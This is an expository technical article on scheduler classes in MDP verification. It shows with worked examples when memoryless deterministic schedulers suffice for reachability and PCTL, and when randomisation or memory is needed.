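# Randomised and deterministic memoryless schedulers in the verification of Markov decision processes

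## What is a scheduler, and what does it mean to check a system under all of them?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system in which some steps happen by chance and others depend on a choice that the model leaves open. MDPs come from operations research and control theory. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, describes a problem that Richard Bellman considered in 1957, in which a machine breaks down and produces defective items at random, and someone has to decide when to inspect or repair it. Computer scientists use the same models for probabilistic model checking, in which a program checks whether a model meets a precise requirement, such as "every message arrives with probability at least 0.99". PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset are the main general-purpose programs of this kind.

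A scheduler is a rule for making the choices that an MDP leaves open. Only once these choices are settled does each event have a definite probability. A scheduler may use the history so far, and it may choose at random. The simplest schedulers do neither and always take the same action in a given state. Many verification algorithms search only these. That is enough for the most common question, whether a single probability stays above or below a bound, but some other questions have a different answer once schedulers may randomise.

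### The model and its open choices

Formally, an MDP has a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set $Act$ of actions and a transition function $\mathbf{P}$. Each state $s$ has a non-empty set $Act(s) \subseteq Act$ of available actions. For an available action $\alpha$, $\mathbf{P}(s,\alpha,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all $s'$. Labels on states, such as "fail" or "delivered", let a requirement refer to them. If every state has exactly one available action, there is nothing to choose and the MDP is a Markov chain.

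Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use a children's board game as their example in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. The players throw a die and pick the fruit it shows, and they win if they empty the trees before a raven reaches the orchard. One face shows a basket and lets them pick any fruit, so the game combines random throws with an open choice. The full game has about 22,500 states.

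In engineering models, often no particular agent makes the choice. Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, lists three sources of choice: the order in which parallel components take their steps, quantities the modeller does not know (such as a message delay between a minimum and a maximum), and an environment that may be hostile.

Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, warns against treating an open choice as an even chance. For example, a model might include two coins, a fair one and a biased one that shows tails with probability 5/6, without specifying which is tossed. The probability of tails then has no single value, because it is 1/2 under one choice and 5/6 under the other. The average, 2/3, would be right only if both coins were equally likely to be picked, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

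### Four classes of scheduler

In the broadest definition, which Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, adopt, a scheduler $\sigma$ maps each finite history of the system to a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state. Two distinctions divide these schedulers into classes. A scheduler is memoryless if its distribution depends only on the current state, and history-dependent otherwise. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and randomised otherwise. In practice each class includes the simpler ones, so that a fixed action counts as a special case of a distribution:

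| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless** | MD: one fixed action for each state | MR: one fixed distribution over actions for each state |
| **History-dependent** | one action for each history | general: one distribution over actions for each history |

The abbreviations MD and MR are common. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) uses them alongside HR, for history-dependent and randomised. A scheduler can also be called a policy, a strategy or an adversary. Memoryless schedulers are sometimes called positional or simple, and deterministic ones pure or non-probabilistic.

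An MDP with ten states and two actions in each has $2^{10} = 1024$ MD schedulers, so a program could in principle try them all. But if even one state offers two actions, there are infinitely many MR schedulers, because the probability of choosing the first action can be any number from 0 to 1. Finite-memory schedulers lie between memoryless schedulers and those that use the whole history. They have finitely many modes and update the current mode at each step. For example, a scheduler that alternates between two actions needs two modes.

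Papers define "scheduler" differently. Katoen's lectures and the Storm tutorial define it as a function from histories to single actions, which excludes randomisation. Kwiatkowska's definition allows randomisation, as does that of Andrés and colleagues, while *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) works mostly with memoryless randomised schedulers. The difference doesn't affect a bound on one reachability probability, because some memoryless deterministic scheduler always attains the maximum and some the minimum. For other properties, "for all schedulers" can mean different things in different papers.

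### The induced Markov chain

Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, the *induced* chain. For a memoryless scheduler, write $\sigma(s,\alpha)$ for the probability that it takes $\alpha$ in state $s$. The chain then moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\mathbf{P}^{\sigma}(s,s') = \sum_{\alpha \in Act(s)} \sigma(s,\alpha)\cdot \mathbf{P}(s,\alpha,s').$$

The probability of moving from one state to another in the induced chain is the average of the actions' transition probabilities, each weighted by the probability that the scheduler chooses that action. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the formula that also covers schedulers with memory, where each state of the induced chain is a pair of a mode and an MDP state. If the scheduler uses the full history, each state of the chain is a whole history,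 so the chain is infinite even when the MDP is small.

A tiny MDP shows the effect of randomisation by itself. In state $s_0$ there are two actions. Action $\alpha$ leads to state $t_1$ with certainty, action $\beta$ leads to $t_2$ with certainty, and the system never leaves $t_1$ or $t_2$ once it is there. There are two MD schedulers. One takes $\alpha$ and reaches $t_1$ with probability 1; the other takes $\beta$ and reaches it with probability 0. An MR scheduler that takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$ gives

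$$\mathbf{P}^{\sigma}(s_0,t_1) = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p,$$

so it reaches $t_1$ with probability $p$, for whichever $p$ one likes. Memory adds nothing here. The system is in $s_0$ only once, at the very start, when there is no history to remember, so every general scheduler acts like one of these MR schedulers.

### Reachability probabilities

The reachability probability in this example, written $\Pr_s^{\sigma}(\lozenge T)$, is the probability that a run from state $s$ under scheduler $\sigma$ ever enters the target set $T$. In a finite induced chain, we can compute it by solving a system of linear equations. Let $x_s$ be the probability from state $s$. Then $x_s = 1$ if $s$ is in $T$, $x_s = 0$ if no path leads from $s$ to $T$, and otherwise $x_s = \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}^{\sigma}(s,s')\cdot x_{s'}$.

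An example from Kwiatkowska's slides has loops. In $s_0$, one action always moves to $s_1$. The other reaches the target with probability 0.5, returns to $s_0$ with probability 0.25 and falls into a dead end with probability 0.25. State $s_1$ has only one action, which moves to $s_0$ with probability 0.1, stays in $s_1$ with probability 0.5 and reaches the target with probability 0.4. The MD scheduler that always chooses the first action in $s_0$ reaches the target with probability 1, because the system can never fall into the dead end. For the other MD scheduler, the probability $x_0$ of reaching the target from $s_0$ satisfies $x_0 = 0.25\,x_0 + 0.5$, so it is 2/3.

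A scheduler can mix the two actions half and half in two ways, which give slightly different probabilities of reaching the target. If it tosses a coin once, before the run begins, and then follows the chosen MD scheduler throughout, the probability is $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = 5/6$, about 0.833. The MR scheduler instead tosses a coin at every visit to $s_0$. Its equations are $x_0 = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12(0.25\,x_0 + 0.5)$ and $x_1 = 0.1\,x_0 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.4$, which give $x_0 = 26/31$, about 0.839. Game theorists call the first kind of strategy mixed and the second kind, which includes every MR scheduler, behavioural. Kuhn's theorem makes the two kinds equivalent for players who forget nothing, but *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (2022) points out that this equivalence relies on unlimited memory.

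### Writing requirements down

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard language for such requirements. It has two kinds of formula. State formulas $\varphi$ are true or false in a state, and path formulas $\psi$ are true or false of a single run:

$$\varphi ::= \mathsf{true} \mid a \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid \neg\varphi \mid \mathsf{P}_{\sim p}[\psi]$$

$$\psi ::= \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$$

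Here $a$ is a label, $\sim$ is one of $<, \le, \ge, >$, and $p$ is a probability. $\mathsf{X}$ means "in the next state". $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ means that the run reaches a state where $\varphi_2$ holds, and $\varphi_1$ holds in every state before it. The superscript $\le k$ requires the run to reach that state within $k$ steps. The abbreviation $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", stands for $\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$. Because $\mathsf{P}_{\sim p}[\psi]$ is itself a state formula, it can occur inside another one.

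Kwiatkowska's example is

$$\mathit{send} \rightarrow \mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\,\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}^{\le 10}\,\mathit{deliver}\,].$$

A specification might require that if the system is in a sending state, then with probability at least 0.95 it reaches a delivery state within ten steps. In an MDP, this probability depends on the scheduler, so the standard semantics requires the bound to hold for all schedulers. Each $\mathsf{P}$ operator has its own implicit "for all schedulers", so a lower bound holds exactly when the minimum probability over all schedulers meets it, and an upper bound holds exactly when the maximum does.

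### For all schedulers, or for some

Whether a property should be required to hold for all schedulers depends on who makes the choices. If the environment makes them, the designer can't control them, so the system has to work whatever they are. Kwiatkowska reports such a check of the protocol that devices on a FireWire cable use to elect a leader. The model had up to 170 million states and left open the order of events and the exact delays. PRISM verified that the devices settle a contest for leadership with probability 1 under every scheduler.

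If a controller makes the choices, one good scheduler is enough, and the task of finding it is called synthesis. The players in the orchard game, for example, need only one way of using the basket that wins often, even if other ways lose more often. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) notes growing interest in controllers that are correct by construction, with their required behaviour specified in temporal logic.

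Whether a bound holds can depend on whether it must hold for all schedulers or only for some scheduler. In the two-action example, the probability of reaching $t_1$ has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so it is at least 0.4 for some scheduler but not for all. MD schedulers attain both extremes, and allowing randomised schedulers changes neither answer.

### Which way the error goes

Suppose a tool checks only some of the schedulers the system allows, for example only memoryless deterministic (MD) schedulers when the environment or the controller can also randomise.

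A "for all" claim can then pass wrongly, because the scheduler that would refute it may lie outside the class. In the two-action example, take the claim that every scheduler reaches $t_1$ with probability either below or above 0.5. The claim passes if we check only the MD schedulers, which give 0 and 1, but the MR scheduler with $p = 0.5$ refutes it. Ábrahám and colleagues use a formula like this to show that checking a claim about all schedulers can implicitly require a search for one particular scheduler. The claim needs a single "for all schedulers" in front of the whole disjunction, which PCTL cannot express. In PCTL, each bound would have its own "for all schedulers", and the disjunction would be false for both MD and MR schedulers.

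Checking only MD schedulers can wrongly reject a "for some" claim, because the only schedulers that satisfy it may lie outside that class. Suppose $\alpha$ sends a job to one server and $\beta$ sends it to another, and the designer wants a controller that uses the first server with probability exactly 0.5. No MD scheduler does this, but one that chooses between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a fair coin toss does.

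If a scheduler in the smaller class violates a "for all" claim, the claim is also false for the larger class, because the larger class contains that scheduler. For the same reason, a "for some" claim that holds for the smaller class also holds for the larger one.

Checking only some of the schedulers a system allows can still give the right verdict. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) examines John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair bit from a biased source: draw two bits, return the first if they differ, and otherwise draw again. In the paper's version, the scheduler picks the bias of each bit from an interval, say 0.59 to 0.61. The two actions stand for the ends of the interval, so a deterministic scheduler can produce only those two biases, and the paper describes randomisation as essential for modelling the problem properly. It also proves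 that MD schedulers give the same verdict as general ones when the requirement is that the two outcomes be equally likely up to a tolerance. Without a proof for this type of requirement, we would not know that MD schedulers give the right answer here, since they leave out every bias between the two ends.

When a claim alternates "for every scheduler" and "there is a scheduler", checking too small a class can make a true claim fail or a false one pass. Let $x$ be the probability of reaching $t_1$ under a first scheduler and $y$ the probability under a second. "For every first scheduler there is a second with $y = x/2$" is true for MR schedulers but false for MD ones, because $x = 1$ requires $y = 0.5$ and MD schedulers give only 0 or 1. "For every first scheduler there is a second whose $y$ differs from $x$ by more than 0.6" is true for MD schedulers, since the second can always give the other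 value, but false for MR ones, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from $x = 0.5$.

Alternation also makes checking hard to compute, which can lead researchers to check a different property instead. In *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, Gerlach, Dobe and colleagues (2023) study whether programs with several threads leak a secret through their output. They ask whether, for every scheduling of the threads, some pattern of added delays makes the output probabilities independent of the secret. With one encoding of this question, the check ran out of memory within 30 minutes on every example, and they judged the other encoding no more practical. Their experiments therefore replaced "for every scheduling" with "for some scheduling". On the smallest example, which has seven states, the check took 16 seconds and the answer was yes. This shows only that at least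 one scheduling can keep the secret, so the program may still leak it if an attacker chooses the scheduling.

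## Why are deterministic memoryless schedulers enough for a bound on one probability?

For reachability in a finite MDP, it is enough to consider MD schedulers. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, state the theorem for a finite MDP and a target set $T$:

$$\sup_{\sigma\ \text{general}} \Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma}(\lozenge T) \;=\; \max_{\sigma\ \text{MD}} \Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma}(\lozenge T).$$

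A single memoryless deterministic (MD) scheduler reaches the target with the highest probability that any scheduler can achieve, whatever the starting state. The same holds for the lowest probability. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that the supremum becomes a maximum because there are only finitely many MD schedulers.

Suppose the requirement is that the system fails with probability at most 0.01 under every scheduler. If the worst MD scheduler gives a failure probability of 0.008, no scheduler that uses memory or randomisation can exceed 0.01.

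### Why memory does not help

Write $x_s$ for the highest probability of reaching $T$ from state $s$ under any scheduler. Then $x_s = 1$ for states in $T$, and for all other states

$$x_s = \max_{\alpha \in Act(s)} \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,\alpha,s')\cdot x_{s'}.$$

These are the optimality equations, also known as Bellman equations. They contain no term for the history because, once a run has arrived in $s$, its chance of reaching $T$ depends only on $s$ and on the choices still to come. In a run that starts in $s$, a scheduler can make the same choices that another scheduler makes after a history ending in $s$, so no history can raise the best remaining chance above $x_s$.

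Value iteration, a standard method for computing these numbers, also gives a proof. It starts with 0 for every state outside $T$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After $n$ rounds, the number for $s$ is the highest probability of reaching $T$ within $n$ steps. Kwiatkowska's example from the previous section illustrates the process. In $s_0$, action $a$ moves to $s_1$, while $b$ reaches the target with probability 0.5, returns to $s_0$ with probability 0.25 or enters a dead end with probability 0.25. From $s_1$, the system reaches the target with probability 0.4, stays put with probability 0.5 or moves to $s_0$ with probability 0.1.

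| Steps allowed | Best probability from $s_0$ | Best probability from $s_1$ | Best action in $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.650 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.788 | $b$ |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.859 | $a$ |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.908 | $a$ |

No scheduler of any kind can reach the target within $n$ steps with a probability higher than the one in row $n$. At the first step, it either picks one action or randomises over several. Randomising gives an average of the actions' probabilities, which is never larger than the largest of them. The scheduler then has $n-1$ steps left, so row $n-1$ bounds its probability of reaching the target in those steps. Every run that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, so the limit of the rows bounds the probability of ever reaching it. Here the limit is 1 for both states.

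It remains to find an MD scheduler that attains the limit. It is not enough to choose, in each state, any action that attains the maximum in the equation. Suppose a state $s$ has an action "wait", which stays in $s$, and an action "go", which leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each. The equation is $x_s = \max(x_s, \tfrac12)$. At the correct value of 1/2, both actions attain the maximum, but a scheduler that always chooses "wait" never reaches the target.

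A scheduler avoids this trap by choosing, among the best actions, one that can bring the system closer to the target. Such an action exists in every state outside $T$ with a positive value. Otherwise there would be a group of these states whose best actions lead only to each other or to states with value 0. We could then scale down all the values in the group slightly and still have numbers at least as large as the right-hand sides of their equations. But the limit of value iteration is the smallest set of numbers with this property, so no such group exists. The trap does not arise for the minimum, because waiting for ever keeps the system away from the target.

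The waiting example also contradicts a detail in the handbook chapter by Baier and colleagues, which says that the equations have a unique solution once every state that cannot reach $T$ gets the value 0. In the example, $s$ can reach $T$, yet every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation. The true value is the *least* solution, as the chapter itself says when it introduces value iteration. This does not affect the theorem about MD schedulers.

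### Why coins do not help

The argument about averages already covers randomised schedulers. A direct calculation also shows how the probability changes as a scheduler shifts weight from one action to another.

Take an MR scheduler and a state $s$ outside $T$ in which it chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ with probability $1-p$. Keep its choices in all other states fixed. Let $A_a$ be the probability that, after taking $a$ in $s$, the system reaches the target before it returns to $s$, and let $R_a$ be the probability that it returns to $s$ first. Define $A_b$ and $R_b$ in the same way for $b$. Each time the system returns to $s$, its chance of reaching the target is the same number $x$ as before, so

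$$x = p\,(A_a + R_a x) + (1-p)(A_b + R_b x),$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{p A_a + (1-p) A_b}{1 - p R_a - (1-p) R_b}.$$

In the example, $A_b = 0.5$ and $R_b = 0.25$ can be read off directly. For $a$ we first have to remove $s_1$ from the picture. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes the technique, called state elimination. State $s_1$ keeps the system for another step with probability 0.5, but it can't keep it for ever, so we delete this loop and divide the other probabilities by $1 - 0.5$. That gives $A_a = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and $R_a = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The formula becomes

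$$x(p) = \frac{0.5 + 0.3p}{0.75 + 0.05p},$$

which rises from 0.667 at $p=0$ through 0.754, 0.839 and 0.921 (at $p$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) to 1 at $p=1$.

It could not have risen and then fallen. The derivative of $x$ with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{A_a(1-R_b) - A_b(1-R_a)}{\bigl(1 - pR_a - (1-p)R_b\bigr)^2}.$$

The numerator does not contain $p$, so its sign never changes. As $p$ grows, $x$ always increases, always decreases or stays constant, so it reaches both its highest and lowest values at endpoints, where the scheduler takes a single action in $s$.

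There is an intuitive reason for this. Write $x_a = A_a/(1-R_a)$ for the value of always taking $a$, and $x_b$ for the value of always taking $b$. Then the formula says

$$x = \frac{p(1-R_a)\,x_a + (1-p)(1-R_b)\,x_b}{p(1-R_a) + (1-p)(1-R_b)}.$$

This is a weighted average of $x_a$ and $x_b$, so it lies between them. Each action is weighted by the probability that the scheduler chooses it and the system then does not return to $s$, so the average depends on which action the scheduler takes on the *last* visit to $s$. In the example, the system returns slightly more often after $b$ than after $a$, so with a fair coin $a$ is the last choice slightly more often. This is why tossing the coin at every visit gave 0.839 in the previous section, while tossing it once at the start gave 0.833.

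The formula needs separate treatment if an action always returns to $s$. Suppose $R_a = 1$ and $R_b < 1$. Then $A_a = 0$, and a scheduler that always takes $a$ keeps returning to $s$ forever and has value 0. If it takes $b$ with any positive probability, it eventually takes $b$, and the formula reduces to $x = A_b/(1-R_b) = x_b$. The value is therefore $x_b$ for every $p < 1$ and 0 at $p = 1$, so the maximum is still attained at $p=0$ and the minimum at $p=1$. If both actions always return to $s$, the value is 0 for every $p$.

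With more than two actions, the value is still a weighted average of all the actions' values, so one of them is at least as good as the average.

We turn an MR scheduler into an MD one by repeating this step for each state with a random choice. Replacing the random choice in $s$ with the better action doesn't lower the value of $s$ or of any other state $u$. From $u$, the system either reaches the target without passing through $s$, which does not depend on the choice in $s$, or it reaches $s$ and from there reaches the target with probability equal to the value of $s$. We then recompute $A$ and $R$ for the next state that still has a random choice. After at most as many rounds as there are states, the scheduler is deterministic and its values are at least as high as the original's.

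### Expected costs

The same calculation works for the expected total cost until the system reaches the target, provided that each step has a non-negative cost and the system reaches the target with probability 1. Let $C_a$ be the expected cost from taking $a$ in $s$ until the system returns to $s$ or reaches the target, and define $C_b$ likewise. The expected total is then $pC_a + (1-p)C_b$ divided by $1 - pR_a - (1-p)R_b$, which is again a weighted average of the values for the two pure choices.

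For instance, a sender might choose between a cheap channel, which costs 1 per attempt and delivers with probability 0.5, and an expensive one, which costs 3 and delivers with probability 0.9. Delivery costs 2 on average if the sender always uses the cheap channel, about 3.33 if it always uses the expensive one, and about 2.86 if it tosses a fair coin before each attempt.

Baier and colleagues give a larger example in their survey of MDP model checking. Several jobs with random durations compete for a few identical processors, and whenever one job finishes, the scheduler may reassign all the processors. To minimise the expected time until every job is done, it should always run the jobs with the longest expected durations. This scheduler is MD because it needs to know only which jobs are left. But if there is a limit on the accumulated cost or the number of steps, such as completing all jobs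 within 10,000 steps, the scheduler also has to track how much of that limit it has used.

### Properties of whole runs

Reachability concerns a single event, but a linear-time property can restrict the whole run, for example by requiring that every request eventually gets an answer. MD schedulers on the original model may not be enough for such properties.

*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives a small example in which randomisation completely replaces memory. From a central state, the scheduler can go to a state marked $a$ or a state marked $b$, and both lead back to the centre. The goal is to see both marks infinitely often. An MD scheduler always goes to the same side, so it succeeds with probability 0. A scheduler with one bit of memory can alternate between the sides and always succeeds. An MR scheduler that tosses a coin in the centre succeeds with probability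 1, because the probability that the coin shows only one side from some point on is 0.

*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) uses an example in which the property requires the system to leave state $s_0$ on the first step, come back, and then stay there for a while. One action makes staying more likely and the other makes leaving more likely. For illustration, suppose the probability of staying is 0.9 under the first action and 0.2 under the second, the other state always leads straight back, and the system must stay for one step after it returns. The MD schedulers succeed with probability $0.1\cdot0.9 = 0.09$ and $0.8\cdot0.2 = 0.16$. The best MR scheduler mixes the actions so that the system stays half the time, and succeeds with probability 0.25. A scheduler that remembers whether the system has already left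 reaches $0.8\cdot0.9 = 0.72$. The derivation of the formula for $x$ fails here because returning to $s_0$ does not restore the original situation, since the system must now stay instead of leave.

The general solution, which Baier and colleagues explain in their handbook chapter, is to include the run's progress towards satisfying the property in the state. A deterministic automaton tracks this progress by reading the labels of the states as the run visits them. The *product* of the MDP and the automaton has states $\langle s,q\rangle$, where $s$ is a state of the MDP and $q$ a state of the automaton. Almost every run of the product eventually stays in an *end component*, a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the system can remain for ever and get from any state to any other. Whether the run satisfies the property depends only on which product states it visits infinitely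 often. The highest probability of satisfying the property is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component in which the scheduler can meet the automaton's acceptance condition. That is a reachability problem, and some MD scheduler on the product solves it.

A scheduler that is memoryless on the product uses memory on the original MDP, because it has to track the state of the automaton. What it must do after reaching a good end component depends on the form of the acceptance condition. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* recalls that, in finite MDPs, MD schedulers suffice for Rabin conditions, which require that for at least one pair of sets the run visits the first only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For Streett conditions, which are the negations of Rabin conditions, the scheduler needs either randomisation or finite memory. Randour's example shows why,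 since "both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often" is a Streett condition.

Randour also reports a theorem by Gimbert and Zielonka about two-player games on finite graphs without chance. In these games, both players can play optimally with deterministic memoryless strategies exactly when their preferences between runs meet two conditions. Roughly, adding the same beginning to two runs must not reverse their order, and a run made by interleaving two others must never be strictly better than both. Reachability meets these conditions. The goal of seeing $a$ and $b$ infinitely often violates the second one, because a run with only $a$ and a run with only $b$ both fail, but interleaving them succeeds.

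### What this means for PCTL

A PCTL formula can nest probability bounds, but the standard algorithm handles them one at a time, from the inside out. For $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2]$, it first finds the states where $\varphi_1$ holds and those where $\varphi_2$ holds. A run that enters a state where neither holds has failed, so the algorithm turns such states into dead ends and then only has to consider reaching a state where $\varphi_2$ holds. It computes the minimum probability of this from each state and marks the states where it is at least 0.95. It then treats the mark as an ordinary label when it evaluates the surrounding formula.

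At each stage the algorithm computes only a minimum or a maximum, and MD schedulers attain both. The result is therefore the same whether "for all schedulers" means all MD schedulers, all MR schedulers or all general ones. Linear programming finds the maximum values in polynomial time. They are the smallest numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy $x_s \ge \sum_{s'}\mathbf{P}(s,\alpha,s')\,x_{s'}$ for every state outside the target and each of its actions, with $x_s = 1$ in the target. The next-step operator $\mathsf{X}$ is simpler because it involves only one choice.

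The operator with a deadline, $\mathsf{U}^{\le k}$, is an exception. In the table above, the best action in $s_0$ is $b$ with up to three steps left and $a$ with four or more. Within four steps, always taking $a$ reaches the target with probability 0.74 and always taking $b$ with probability 0.664. The best scheduler takes $a$ first, switches to $b$ if the process returns to $s_0$, and reaches the target with probability 0.788. It has to count steps but does not need to randomise. PCTL tools get the right answer because they compute the table row by row, which takes the remaining steps into account. A tool that only checked each MD scheduler of the original model would get the wrong answer.

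Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, measured how much memory a scheduler needs when there is a deadline. In an MDP with $n$ states, a scheduler that counts can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability with at most $\log\log(1/\varepsilon) + n + 1$ memory states, and in the worst case it needs about that many.

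The bounds can be checked one at a time because each $\mathsf{P}$ operator quantifies over all schedulers separately, so two operators in the same formula may have different worst cases. This does not work in synthesis, where one fixed scheduler has to satisfy the entire formula.

The proof requires a model with finitely many states, a scheduler that can see which state it is in, and a single objective to be maximised or minimised. If a specification demands a probability of exactly 0.8, or bounds two probabilities at once, the best endpoint for $p$ may not satisfy it, since the solution can lie strictly between the endpoints.

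### Infinitely many states

MDPs with infinitely many states arise from models of queues, counters and unbounded message buffers. In such MDPs, schedulers may get arbitrarily close to a highest probability that none of them attains. For example, suppose the scheduler is on a ladder with rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on. On rung $i$ it can climb to the next rung or jump, and a jump reaches the target with probability $1-2^{-i}$. A jump from the next rung is always more likely to succeed, but a scheduler that climbs for ever never jumps. The supremum is therefore 1, and no scheduler attains it.

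MD schedulers still do as well as any others at reaching a target in such models. Kiefer and colleagues cite Ornstein's theorem that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some MD scheduler comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum from all states at once. On the ladder, a scheduler that jumps from a sufficiently high rung does this.

For *avoiding* a target, however, memoryless schedulers can be much worse than general ones. In another of their examples, a state $s$ has infinitely many actions. Action $i$ (for $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$) leads to a failure state with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise back to $s$. Any memoryless scheduler, randomised or not, runs the same positive risk at every visit, so it eventually fails with probability 1. Finite memory doesn't help either. But a scheduler that counts its visits can take action $n+1$ on the first, $n+2$ on the second, and so on. Its total risk is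 then at most $2^{-n}$, which can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough $n$. The claim "every scheduler fails with probability at least 0.99" is therefore true if we consider only MD and MR schedulers, but false in general. This can't happen in a finite model, because finitely many actions means there is a smallest positive risk.

If each state has only finitely many successors, there is always an optimal MD scheduler for avoiding a target. Even in such models, visiting a set of states infinitely often can require infinite memory. Kiefer and colleagues construct a model in which every finite-memory scheduler succeeds with probability 0, while schedulers with unlimited memory can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The later paper *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) shows that a step counter and one extra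 bit are enough memory to come arbitrarily close to the optimum for all parity objectives. These objectives give each state a number and require the largest number that occurs infinitely often to be even.

The choice of scheduler class can also determine whether a problem is decidable. Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen, in *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties*, study programs that communicate through unbounded channels that randomly lose messages. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some scheduler visits a given set of program locations infinitely often with positive probability. The question is decidable if only finite-memory schedulers are allowed, and they recommend this restriction.

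Adding an opponent can make memory necessary. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) describes a game with infinitely many states in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The first player has an optimal strategy, but none that is memoryless or uses only a step counter. In an MDP, which has a single decision-maker, if an optimal scheduler for reachability exists, there is also an optimal MD scheduler.

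### Requirements on the distribution over states

Some requirements restrict the probability distribution $\mu_t$ over states that a scheduler produces at each time $t$, rather than the runs. This is natural when the MDP describes one member of a large population. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, mention a model of drug absorption in which each run follows a single molecule. The distribution corresponds to the drug's concentration in different parts of the body, which is what can be measured.

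Their objective is to keep this distribution concentrated. They measure its spread by the entropy

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_s \mu(s)\ln\mu(s),$$

which is 0 if the system is certainly in one state and $\ln n$ if it is equally likely to be in any of $n$ states. The scheduler has to keep the entropy below a threshold at all times, except perhaps during a few initial steps.

One of their instances has an MR solution but no MD one. The system starts in a state with two actions. Taking $a$ spreads it evenly over five states at step 1, and taking $b$ does the same at step 2. Either way, the entropy peaks at $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If the scheduler instead tosses a fair coin, only half of the probability is spread out at any one time while the other half sits in a single state, and the peak is

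$$\tfrac12\ln 5 + \ln 2 \approx 1.50.$$

The coin adds the term $\ln 2$ because we no longer know which branch the system took, but this is smaller than the reduction of $\tfrac12\ln 5$. With a threshold of 1.55, the MR scheduler therefore passes and both MD schedulers fail. In another of the paper's examples, with four states and a threshold of 1.092, a scheduler that takes one action with probability 0.7 succeeds, while neither deterministic choice does.

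Randomisation helps here because the entropy limit applies at *every* step, so it behaves like several requirements at once. The randomised scheduler lowers the peak at step 1 but raises the entropy at step 2. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts. If the limit applied at only one step, some deterministic scheduler would therefore do at least as well as any randomised one, and Akshay and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Randomisation can also be necessary for requirements without a logarithm. In the two-action MDP of the previous section, only a randomised scheduler can ensure that no state has a probability above 0.6 after the first step.

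In another of their instances, no memoryless scheduler keeps the entropy below a threshold of 0.75, but a scheduler with one bit of memory does. The instance has five states and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and a memoryless scheduler can vary only the probability of choosing $a$. Akshay and colleagues plot the entropy after one, two and three steps against this probability, and for every value at least one of the three curves is at 0.77 or above. With a scheduler that uses its one bit of memory to alternate between $a$ and $b$, the entropy never exceeds 0.73.

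To choose well for such objectives, a scheduler needs to take into account the current distribution over states as well as the current state. Akshay and colleagues prove that if any scheduler meets the entropy limit, then so does one whose choices depend only on these two things. Even these schedulers sometimes have to randomise, as the example with the two peaks shows. Finding a good one is much harder than computing a reachability probability. Akshay and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable entropy to within a certain fixed error, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve propositional satisfiability. This remains true if the search covers only memoryless schedulers.

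## Which probabilities can each class of schedulers produce exactly?

A requirement can specify an exact probability instead of a bound. For example, an audit might have to select a file with probability 0.2. To check such a requirement, we need to know the lowest and highest probabilities and also which values between them schedulers can produce. The *achievable set* of a class of schedulers is the set of values $\Pr_{s_0}^{\sigma}(\lozenge T)$ for schedulers $\sigma$ in the class.

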